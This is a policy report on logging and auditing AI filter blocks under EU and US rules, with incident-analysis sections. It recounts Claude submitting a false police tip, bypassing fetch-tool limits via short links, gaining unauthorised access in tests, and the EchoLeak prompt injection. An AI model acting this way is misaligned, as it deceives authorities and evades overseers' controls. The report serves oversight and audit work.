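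None of the new duties requires OpenAI to publish how many answers it blocks, but the logs could become important evidence. An assessment of how ChatGPT handles questions about suicide would be weak without figures on how many dangerous answers the filters stopped, how many they missed, and how many harmless ones they blocked. Slaughter and May (2026) point out that risk assessments may be harder for AI services because their models and features change quickly. OpenAI must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on these risks.

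The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the chat function doesn't always search the web and that the Commission doesn't appear to have separated chat from search. They see a case for treating chat as a system "related" to search, which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessment. Until the Commission clarifies this, the log should record whether ChatGPT searched the web before a filter acted, so that OpenAI can separate the interventions that are clearly covered from those that may not be.

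### Whether a blocked answer requires a statement of reasons

Article 17 of the DSA covers only hosting services, and only restrictions based on information the user provided. ChatGPT's designation doesn't settle whether ChatGPT meets either condition. The DSA divides intermediary services into those that transmit information, those that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and those that host it, but it doesn't specify where search engines belong.

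*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) describes a narrow reading of the definition of hosting by Hacker and colleagues, who argue that it excludes large generative models because the model writes the text that users request. EU case law gives this some support. A company can lose its protection as a neutral host by actively promoting what its users post, and a company whose model writes the text is even more involved.

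Lorente and Gardhouse agree that the model's answers aren't hosted content, but they argue that prompts and custom GPTs are. Users provide both, and ChatGPT stores them at users' request. For prompts, the request is implied, because the conversation can't continue unless ChatGPT keeps earlier messages.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) gives a different argument for classifying ChatGPT as a hosting service, which is that its search function stores users' feedback to personalise results. Even if that is right, ChatGPT's answers still aren't information that the user provided.

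Lorente and Gardhouse's reading seems the strongest because it follows what users supply and expect the service to keep. They don't discuss one odd consequence, which is that a user may be entitled to a statement of reasons when an input filter rejects a prompt, but probably not when an output filter stops the answer to the same prompt. An input filter judges the user's own words and withholds part of the service because of them, whereas an output filter judges the model's words. Article 17 may apply to the rejected prompt because it covers partial suspensions of a service.

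In the veterinary laboratory's case, an output filter blocked the answer, so the technician probably couldn't demand a statement. If an input filter had stopped the question instead, the technician would have had a better claim. A provider could therefore avoid the duty by moving its checks from prompts to answers, which would make no difference to most users.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that declining one prompt doesn't "suspend" anything, since the user can still see the prompt and ask another question. The courts have given little guidance, and according to *Searching for Answers*, none had interpreted the DSA's definition of a search engine as it applies to generative AI by February 2026. Another article on Verfassungsblog (2026) says the EU's AI Act coordinates its risk rules with the DSA's but doesn't settle which content moderation rules apply to generative AI.

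Even under the broader readings, few of these decisions would reach the DSA Transparency Database. Only online platforms have to submit their statements, and Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that ChatGPT counts as one for public GPTs but not for private prompts. On their reading, OpenAI would have to submit a decision to remove a custom GPT from its store, but not a decision to block a prompt.

The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's transparency report. Every intermediary service, host or not, has to fill in the sheets on own-initiative moderation. Those sheets cover measures that affect the information users provide or their ability to provide it, as well as "other related restrictions of the service". A blocked answer might count as one of these other restrictions, but OpenAI and a competitor could interpret the phrase differently and publish totals that differ by millions.

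Some people already treat ChatGPT's answers as content covered by the DSA. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, had two conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and tested OpenAI's DSA reporting form. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. If answers aren't hosted content, OpenAI may have had no duty under the DSA to handle those reports, which is a good reason for the Commission to clarify whether they are.

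Until it does, a provider that logs the stage at which each block occurred could produce statements for blocked prompts if a court required them, without reconstructing millions of old decisions.

### Logs and serious incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must automatically log the events needed to identify risks and monitor the system after release. The providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one in which the system directly or indirectly leads to:

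- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

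*The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including these duties. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

One blocked answer would almost never be a serious incident, but a pattern of blocks could be. Suppose a filter repeatedly cut off a recruitment tool's assessments of applicants who mentioned a particular religion. Each log entry would look minor, but together the entries could show a breach of the rules against discrimination. The provider would find the breach only by counting interventions for different groups of applicants.

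The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which include those behind the leading chatbots. Their developers have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone that duty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, sets deadlines for the first report:

| Event involving the model | First report due within |
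|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. After the first report, the developer updates the authorities at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then submits a final report within 60 days.

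The code doesn't require routine totals of blocked answers, but intervention logs matter after an incident. The developer has to analyse which outputs led to the incident and whether any safeguards failed, and report related patterns, which can include near misses. If a filter had stopped 40 similar requests in the month before one got through, those blocks would be relevant.

### Three US state laws

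California, New York and Illinois have laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Any of four events counts as a critical safety incident:

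- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

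Blocking a request for help with a biological weapon isn't on this list. Of the listed events, an intervention log is most likely to reveal the last, because it doesn't require an injury. If a monitor repeatedly paused an agent that was disabling its own logging, the resulting `pause_agent` entries could be the first evidence of a reportable incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *The Paypers* (November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the other two laws but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) describes the audit requirement as a first for a US state. These audits could use intervention logs even when no incident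 has occurred.

If a company discovered on 1 February 2027 that a theft of its model's weights had led to an injury, it would have to report by 4 February under a 72-hour rule, by 6 February under the EU's code, and by 16 February in California. If the theft had not led to an injury, the company would still have to report it under the EU's code, but not under California's provision on weights. A company subject to all three rules needs logs that its staff can search within three days.

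### One code in several reports

The crosswalk below follows the internal code "biological agents" through two invented events. The first is the veterinary laboratory's interrupted question. In the second, a filter misses a request, the model gives expert help, and someone uses that help to release a pathogen that kills 60 people. The provider then closes that person's account because of the prompts.

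| Report | Does it require intervention counts? | The laboratory's question | The missed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA transparency report | Yes, for restrictions on users' information | Probably nothing | The closed account |
| DSA statement of reasons | One record for each restriction | Probably none | One for the closed account, if the service is a host |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | None | A serious-incident report, if the system was high-risk |
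| EU code of practice | No, except for patterns linked to an incident | None | First report within 10 days |
| California's SB 53 | No | None | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | None | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | None | Evidence for the annual audit, from 2028 |
| The provider's own report | The provider decides | One blocked attempt, one affected conversation, no unanswered user | Nothing in the count of blocks |

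The last row shows why a low number of blocks isn't evidence of safety. The worse event isn't counted because the filter never acted. Incident reports and intervention counts therefore have to link to the same log, so that an investigator who starts with the harm can look for where the filter should have blocked an output.

If the provider did include the laboratory's block in its DSA report, it would have to choose one of the EU's categories. The nearest is "Risk for public security", which would again make a routine question about cattle samples sound alarming. The provider could add a subcategory called "Biological agents" and explain that it includes precautionary blocks.

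Other codes fit worse. The EU's list has a value for phishing, under scams, but none for malware, so a `cyber` code would map to at least two categories. Anthropic's `frontier_llm` refusals would legitimately go in the residual category.

The provider should keep its own codes as the original record, because nobody can recover them from the published totals. It should also publish the crosswalk from those codes to the report's categories with each report.

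### What AI companies publish themselves

The figures AI companies voluntarily publish mostly concern accounts and crimes. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. The page also gives the number of government requests for user data, which are unrelated to blocked answers.

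The child-safety figures are valuable, but they don't measure how many outputs OpenAI's filters stopped. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that it scans the images and videos users upload and compares them with known abuse material. A person reviews possible new material before the company reports it. The total could therefore rise because of more users, a better scanner or more abuse.

Figures on account bans and appeals are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. Suppose a company bans 1,000,000 accounts, receives 50,000 appeals and grants 2,000. It has granted 4% of appeals and reversed 0.2% of bans. Neither percentage is the error rate for bans. Many people with a good case never appeal, perhaps because opening a new account is easier, and those who do appeal probably differ from those who don't.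 Estimating the error rate reliably would require reviewing a random sample of bans.

Appeals against bans also reveal little about individual blocks. OpenAI's 2024 report says users whose accounts it has closed can generally appeal to a human reviewer, but it describes no such review for users who had a single answer blocked. Blocked answers probably affect far more people than closed accounts do, but the public knows less about them.

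When companies do publish figures on mistaken blocks, they tend to report improvements without giving the starting number. Anthropic, for example, announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. That could mean a drop from 10,000 fallbacks a day to 1,500, or from 100 to 15. A biologist choosing between two companies' models needs to know how many questions each one blocks now.

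For a fair comparison, each company would have to publish at least the following for the same period:

| Figure | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Blocked attempts, affected conversations and conversations left without an answer | Retries and fallback change the first number but may not change the others |
| All attempts and all conversations | Larger services block more even if their filters are no stricter |
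| Totals by category and ground | Commercial rules would otherwise count as safety measures |
| Share of harmless cases in a random sample of blocks, with the sample size | Appeals miss most mistakes |
| Share of harmful cases in a random sample of delivered answers | A filter that blocks very little may be missing a great deal |
| Dates of changes to filters, codes and counting rules | A change in the total may not reflect a change in users' behaviour |

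Even then, a company whose customers are mostly laboratories would block more biology questions than one whose customers are mostly shops. Regulators could reduce that problem by sending every company the same test questions and publishing the results next to the totals from real use.

The EU could collect most of these figures by adding a sheet for AI-generated output to its existing template. The sheet would apply whether or not a blocked answer counts as hosted content, so companies could decide what to count without settling that question. The Commission would probably need to add categories for cyber harm and biological agents. It would also have to define "conversation", since an AI agent can work on one task for hours without a person typing anything.

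## Using intervention logs to analyse AI incidents

Incident databases and intervention logs cover almost opposite sets of events. The databases list cases, mostly from news reports, in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Intervention logs contain outputs that a filter stopped, most of which harmed no one because nobody received them. If a provider's filters start catching more of the dangerous answers, its log will grow, while the number of its publicly known incidents may fall.

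An analyst can start from a harmful event and search the intervention log for similar requests that a filter stopped, or for signs that it stopped this one too late. The analyst also needs to know whether each logged decision was right, which the reason code doesn't show.

### Four possible outcomes

A *near miss* is an event that would have caused harm if luck or a last safeguard hadn't prevented it.

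| Case | What happened | Can it become an incident? | Can it be a near miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct block | The system stopped a harmful output before it had any effect | No | Yes, if other safeguards had already failed |
| Wrongful block | The system stopped a harmless output | Yes, if someone needed the answer | Yes, if they got help elsewhere in time |
| Missed output | A harmful output went through without an intervention | Yes | Yes, if something else prevented the harm |
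| Late or partial block | The system acted after part of a harmful output had reached someone, or after an agent had done some damage | Yes, if that part caused harm | Yes, if it didn't |

The filter's interruption of the veterinary laboratory's answer is a wrongful block because the whole answer was harmless. Only blocks of harmful outputs count as late or partial, so each event gets one label.

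Wrongful blocks are an easily overlooked source of incidents. Suppose a parent asks what to do after a child has swallowed a relative's heart pills, and a filter for drug questions blocks the answer. If the parent waits an hour before calling a doctor and the child gets worse, the block has contributed to an injury. The log would contain only a block in the drugs category, which a dashboard would probably count as a success.

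Nobody can assign these labels reliably when a filter acts, so they belong in a separate review field that starts as "not reviewed". Missed outputs have no block entry, so a reviewer has to create a record from the conversation, unless a rule in monitoring mode matched the output and left a `would_have_acted` entry.

### Near misses and hazards

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police later found that the submission had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. This was a missed output, because Anthropic's systems let the model send the form. It was also a near miss, because a safeguard outside those systems kept the tip from investigators.

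Whether the false tip was an "AI incident" depends on the definition. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection, includes "near harm" events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes these as behaviours that would have caused harm if not for other factors in the environment, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The OECD requires actual harm for an incident and calls an event that could plausibly lead to one a *hazard*. The false tip would probably be an incident for the AIID and a hazard for the OECD.

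A correct block is harder to classify. The AIID's wording suits traffic, where a near miss might mean that another driver braked in time. But a filter is part of the provider's own service, so the provider can argue that the service worked and there was no near miss. Counting every correct block would also overwhelm the databases, because one large provider could probably add more entries in a day than the roughly 750 incidents the AIID had collected by 2024.

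A more practical rule would count a block as a near miss only if the last check caught the output after the earlier ones had missed it. The separate result for each check would show whether this had happened.

### How databases classify an event

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main classification schemes. The last column below shows one possible reading of the false tip, based on public information.

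| Scheme | What it classifies | Possible entry for the false tip |
|---|---|---|
| AI Harm Taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Whether the harm is tangible or intangible, and whether it happened, nearly happened or may still happen | Near miss |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure | A language model; cause unknown |
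| OECD common reporting framework, February 2025 | 29 criteria, including who was affected, how autonomous the system was, and whether it caused the harm directly or contributed to it | An autonomous agent; police affected |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Whether a person or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and when it arose | An AI; intent and timing disputable |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Seven domains of risk with 24 subdomains | Misinformation, or a failure of the AI system |

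MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses both MIT taxonomies, and the AIID hosts several schemes. Sidhu and colleagues consider this variety useful, because classifying incidents by cause helps answer different questions from classifying them by harm. They worry more about conflicting definitions, since a legal definition determines what a company must report.

Even a simple field such as timing can be ambiguous. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on the market when it sent the tip, but Anthropic was running it internally. One coder could reasonably place the event after deployment and another during testing.

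### Disagreement, missing facts and changing definitions

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) explains that the AIID attaches several reports to each incident because people often disagree about how to characterise it fairly. The database originally left incidents untitled, partly because descriptions change as people learn more, but it has since added titles.

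Paeth and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports in the AI Incident Database in 2024. Coders had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 of the incidents and the GMF taxonomy to 188, or at most 29% and 25% of the total. Two years later, Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy covered the whole database. A chart of harm types drawn from the coded incidents may therefore not represent the rest.

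CSET repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and instructions to make coders more consistent. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced variation between coders but didn't eliminate it, partly because coders have different cultural and personal experiences. They report no agreement score, so readers can't tell how much variation remains. Intangible harm is especially hard to code, because a coder often can't establish whether it occurred or only might have.

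Many facts are also missing. Some exist but aren't public, such as the exact configuration of a system. Others may be unrecoverable because the operator never logged them or someone destroyed the logs. Even with good records, it may be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI. GMF handles these gaps by marking each label as "known" or "potential" and keeping the supporting passage and the coder's reasoning. A provider should do the same for anything it infers from an intervention log.

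Changes in definitions affect old records too. The AIID's editors have used "issue" for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected, and in 2024 they planned to align the term with the OECD's "hazard". Categories can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" if they were classified with a list of AI methods written before transformers, the design behind today's language models.

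Even the number of known incidents can change. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. An AI wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns that the monitor doesn't represent its official views.

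Incidents can be hard to count from logs because the same fault in a popular model can harm thousands of people in nearly the same way. The AI Incident Database's editors have proposed calling such events *variants* if they share causes and systems and produce similar harms. An incident identifier in the log can link all the relevant entries.

### Which incident fields a log can fill

Suppose an agent with access to a company's e-mail starts sending a customer list to an outsider, and a privacy filter stops it halfway. Software could copy some of the decision record into an incident report, but an investigator would have to fill in the rest of the report.

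| Incident field | What the log can supply | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | When the filter acted | When the harm began and ended |
| System | Versions of the model and filter | Details of software the provider doesn't run |
| Risk domain | A first guess, from the category | Whether that was the actual risk |
| Harm or near miss | How much got through before the block | What the recipient did with it |
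| Type and severity of harm | Nothing | Injury, financial loss or loss of privacy |
| Affected party | Nothing reliable | The customers on the list |
| Technical cause | Which checks failed, at most | Why the agent sent the list |
| Intent | Nothing | Whether somebody instructed the agent to send it |
| Autonomy | That an agent was involved | How closely a person was supervising it |

The cause is the easiest field in an incident report to fill in wrongly. A reason code records why a filter acted, whereas the cause field should record why the AI produced the output. In this example, the reason is "privacy", but the cause might be a vague request, a hidden instruction in an e-mail or a fault in training. Copying "privacy" into the cause field would make the report look complete but wouldn't help anyone prevent a repeat.

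The harm field has a similar problem. A `cyber` block might concern an attack that would have cost a shop money, exposed patients' records or shut down a power station, so no crosswalk can convert the code into a type of harm. The log often omits the affected party too, because it identifies the account that used the AI, whose owner may be the victim, the culprit or neither.

### Evidence an investigator needs

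Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups. *System factors* come from how a developer built the agent, such as its training data and standing instructions. *Contextual factors* come from the task, the tools and the information available to it. *Cognitive errors*, a term that doesn't imply a human-like mind, are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted.

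Each group requires different evidence.

| Evidence | What to keep | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Standing instructions, the user's requests, web pages and other outside material, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and the results of every filter | Whether the request was unclear or a hidden instruction diverted the agent |
| System documentation | Changes to training and software, exact versions, and settings such as the random seed | Whether an update introduced the fault, and whether investigators can reproduce it |
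| Tool records | Versions, permissions, every call and reply, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use | What the agent actually changed |

An intervention log supplies only part of the information in the first row. The model's written reasoning can suggest where things went wrong, but it can be as unreliable as a stated reason for a refusal. Investigators should therefore check it against the tool records.

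EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the limits of public information. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public accounts that Copilot's safeguards had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Block codes wouldn't have helped, because the filters hadn't blocked anything.

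Retention rules can make missed outputs even harder to investigate. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. The provider therefore keeps the most evidence about events it has already noticed. If a customer's agent had sent the Philadelphia tip under those terms, the provider could have deleted the text by 17 August, 51 days before the police learned of it. A 60-day period would still have ended three weeks before the police learned of it.

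Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases or handling financial decisions, even if nobody has reported an incident. It would be sensible to do the same when agents send forms to public authorities.

### The false tip and other actions on real websites

Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police had been unaware of the incident until then.

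Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It withheld some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the websites and at the organisations' request, so the assessments below are inferences from short descriptions.

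| What Claude did | Would a block code have helped? | More useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw | Only if a cyber filter was running | The commands and the server's address |
| Submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have | Probably not | A record of every form submitted, with the site's reply |
| Worked around a token or fee to reach data | Yes, if the log included the site's refusal | A refusal followed by access to the same data |
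| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool | Yes, if the log included the tool's refusal | The final address behind each short link |

More detailed reason codes would have done little to help catch the false tip, because the text of a tip looks harmless and a filter can't easily tell that the sender knows nothing about the case. An action rule would have worked better. If Anthropic had logged each form submission in monitoring mode, a nightly search of the log for police and government sites could have found the tip by the next day, provided somebody read the results. Each entry would have needed to include the type of form as well as the web address, because a model performing random tasks would also submit many harmless searches.

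For the workarounds, block codes are more promising. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. That often leaves a refusal in the log, followed by a success. An invented example might look like this:

| Time | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:01 | Requests a page of public records | The fetch tool refuses the address |
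| 09:00:09 | Creates a short link to the page | Success |
| 09:00:14 | Requests the short link | Success; it leads to the refused page |

Each log entry looks routine on its own. An analyst who only counted blocks would see one successful block and miss that the short link then got around it. A search for blocked requests followed by successful requests to the same final address would find the workaround, but only if the log records where the short link led.

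#### Searching transcripts instead

Without suitable codes, a company has to search the transcripts, the full records of what its models read and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how difficult that can be. It covers the more serious cases in the OECD's entry, in which Claude entered other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The scan missed some transcripts of tests in which Claude also had access. Staff discovered these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found the fourth incident among them.

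Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This doesn't rule out smaller problems, such as a false tip.

Reason codes from the usual cyber filters couldn't have narrowed this search, because the models ran without those filters, as is standard in such tests. A field showing whether each test had internet access would have helped more, but only if it recorded the connections that the software actually made. The test environments were misconfigured and Claude had been told that it had no access, so a field copied from the intended settings would have been wrong.

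Anthropic has since added a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that looks for models trying to escape a test environment, probing it aggressively or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could have caught the security breaches early, but probably not the false tip, because a model working on web pages is supposed to have internet access and filling in a form isn't an escape attempt.

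Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has also cut live web access for internal evaluations. That prevents similar bypasses in those tests, but customers' agents still need the web, so their logs have to make bypasses easy to find.

### When an alert doesn't confirm a stop

OpenAI's alerts for agents can record a block that came too late, because the monitor runs alongside the agent. Anthropic's classifier acts before the tool runs, so a block should mean that the action didn't happen. If an agent finishes a harmful file upload at 10:02:03 and OpenAI registers a block at 10:02:05, the event is a late block, even though `request_paused` is true.

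OpenAI tells deployers to use the request and response identifiers in the alert to find the affected work in their own records, then check the task's state and the tool records. It also advises them to stop sending further actions for that conversation and not to retry automatically. An incident record should therefore have separate fields for four facts:

- whether the monitor raised a concern
- whether OpenAI registered a block
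- whether the agent actually stopped
- whether anyone reversed what it had already done

The alert answers only the first two. A deployer that doesn't keep tool records may never learn the others.

People's responses to a pause can also help with the review label. In some products, OpenAI lets users read the findings and allow the agent to continue if they believe its actions were safe. If users often do this for one type of alert, the monitor may be too sensitive, though some people will click to continue without checking. This evidence isn't available for conversations that can't resume, including those under zero data retention.

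Some incidents also don't fit OpenAI's specific alert types. The false police tip wasn't clearly a transfer of sensitive data, improper access or destruction, so it might have been labelled `other` or produced no alert.

For this reason, organisations need reports from people as well as automatic monitors. In research by Yan and colleagues on generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of production incidents and monitors caught the rest. Production incidents include technical faults as well as harm, so the figure may not apply to dangerous outputs. It still supports giving users and outsiders a way to report problems, with an identifier that staff can trace to the log. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their records for 81 days, but there is no sign that it identified the sender as an AI.

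### Aviation as a model

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that aviation explicitly inspired the AIID, because incident reporting had helped make flying much safer. Aviation investigators study near misses as well as crashes, which gives them many more cases to learn from. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

Aviation's main lesson for intervention logs is to look beyond the final action. Ezell and colleagues describe a system that sorts the causes of aviation incidents into four levels, applied here to the false tip:

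| Level in aviation | Possible question about the false tip |
|---|---|
| Unsafe act | Why did the model submit the form? |
| Preconditions | Why could it reach a live police website? |
| Supervision | Who approved random web pages for the task, and with what limits? |
| Organisation | Why did it take 81 days for the police to find out? |

Even if a reason code had been recorded, it would have described only the unsafe act. Investigators would still have needed project plans, permissions and interviews to answer the other questions.

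Aviation reporting systems also make it easier to admit mistakes. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. AI companies might share more near misses under a similar arrangement, since a detailed report can otherwise attract lawsuits and bad publicity. But too generous a waiver would let a company avoid responsibility for a known fault by reporting it first.

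The comparison with aviation has other limits. A pilot usually knows when two aircraft have come too close, but a user may not recognise a dangerous answer, and the person at risk may not know that an AI was involved. AI services also change far more often than aircraft, so a lesson about one model may not apply to its replacement. Filters can act millions of times a day, too often for people to write a report on each block.

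A provider could report every late block that caused or nearly caused serious harm, every case in which only the last check worked, and a random sample of other blocks. The random sample matters because voluntary reports can show how things go wrong but not how often. If a provider reported 50 near misses one year and 100 the next, its service might have become more dangerous, or its staff might have become more willing to report.

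## How outsiders can check the codes

Providers write their own intervention logs, and the totals can make a provider look careful or careless. An outside auditor therefore has to check four things, each with different evidence.

| Question | Example of a failure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Is each record complete? | The entry has no filter version | Software checks the fields, then a person reads a sample |
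| Is the code right? | A commercial refusal has a safety code | Independent coders relabel a random sample |
| Are records missing? | A filter blocked an answer and nothing logged it | The auditor compares the log with records the provider didn't write |
| Do the codes keep their meaning over time? | Privacy cases move into "other" overnight | The same coders label old and new records |

A log that passes one check can fail another. For example, it might have a complete, accurate entry for each of 9,000 blocks but no entry for another 1,000.

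Software can find blank fields, but staff facing a required field may enter anything that lets them continue. In one of the 25 EU statements that Brandes examined, the platform admitted that it didn't know when the content was created and had entered the date of its decision so that it could upload the statement. In another, the language field contained "German" even though the keyword meant that the content wasn't in German. A program could catch that contradiction, but only someone who read the explanation in the first statement would learn that the date was false.

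Auditors can also look for totals that make no sense, without seeing any content. Trujillo and colleagues found that in the EU database's first 100 days, X labelled 99.8% of the items it moderated as synthetic media, a value meant for things like AI-generated content, and only a handful as text. That is hardly credible for a site built around short written posts. X also gave illegality as the ground for every statement, although 43% had the keyword "other", which X explained as a policy violation.

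### Relabelling a random sample

To find out how often the codes are wrong, an auditor can have independent coders label some of the records again:

1. The auditor picks records from the whole log with random numbers that the provider can't predict.
2. Two coders read the text, the filter results and the rule document. They see neither the provider's code nor each other's.
3. A third coder settles any disagreements.
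4. The auditor compares the final labels with the provider's codes.

The coders have to work blind because people who see an existing label tend to accept it.

If the coders disagree with the provider on 40 of 400 records, the error rate in the sample is 10%. The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 3 points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. A sample of 400 gives about the same margin for a log of 40 million records as for one of 40,000. Halving the margin would take four times as many records, or 1,600.

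A simple random sample works badly for rare categories. If toxins account for 0.5% of blocks, a sample of 400 will contain about two toxin blocks. The auditor can instead draw a fixed number from each category, then weight each category's error rate by its size. If 20% of 10,000 biology codes and 5% of 90,000 cyber codes are wrong, the log has 6,500 errors in 100,000 records, or 6.5%. Averaging the two rates without weighting them would give 12.5%.

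The direction of the errors matters as much as the number. If 20 of the 40 errors were commercial refusals coded as safety refusals and 20 were safety refusals coded as commercial, the provider's totals would still be about right. If 38 were commercial refusals coded as safety refusals and only 2 were the reverse, the provider would have overstated its safety refusals by 36 in every 400 records, or 9% of the log.

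Some of the 40 may be honest disagreements. The auditor should publish how often the two coders disagreed with each other, and their kappa. If they disagreed on 9% of records, a 10% disagreement rate with the provider would be poor evidence of careless coding.

Auditors also need the text to relabel records, so if a provider deletes text after 60 days, an annual auditor can check only the last two months. The auditor could instead draw a sample every month and have the provider preserve just those records.

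### Answers that no filter stopped

An auditor who samples only blocked outputs can't find harmful answers that the filters missed. To find those, the auditor has to sample outputs that went through, but harmful answers may be so rare there that a sample contains none.

An auditor who reads 3,000 randomly chosen delivered answers and finds nothing harmful can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of all delivered answers are harmful. If a share p of delivered answers is harmful, the chance that n random answers include no harmful ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

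Even a rate of 0.1% may mean many harmful answers. In the earlier example of a service with 500,000 attempts and 600 blocks in a day, 499,400 attempts went through. If 0.1% of those produced harmful answers, the service would give about 500 harmful answers a day, nearly as many as the filters blocked. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the auditor would have to read 300,000 answers.

The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful answer they read. If they catch only 80%, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Auditors can measure the catch rate by mixing in answers they already know to be harmful.

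An auditor can find more misses for the same effort by concentrating on answers that scored just below a filter's threshold. But a filter may give a very low score to a harmful answer it can't interpret, so the auditor still has to draw some of the sample from all delivered answers.

This kind of sampling intrudes on privacy much more than sampling blocked outputs does, because nearly all of the conversations are harmless. If a customer has zero data retention, the provider has no text to sample.

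### Why a signed log can still have gaps

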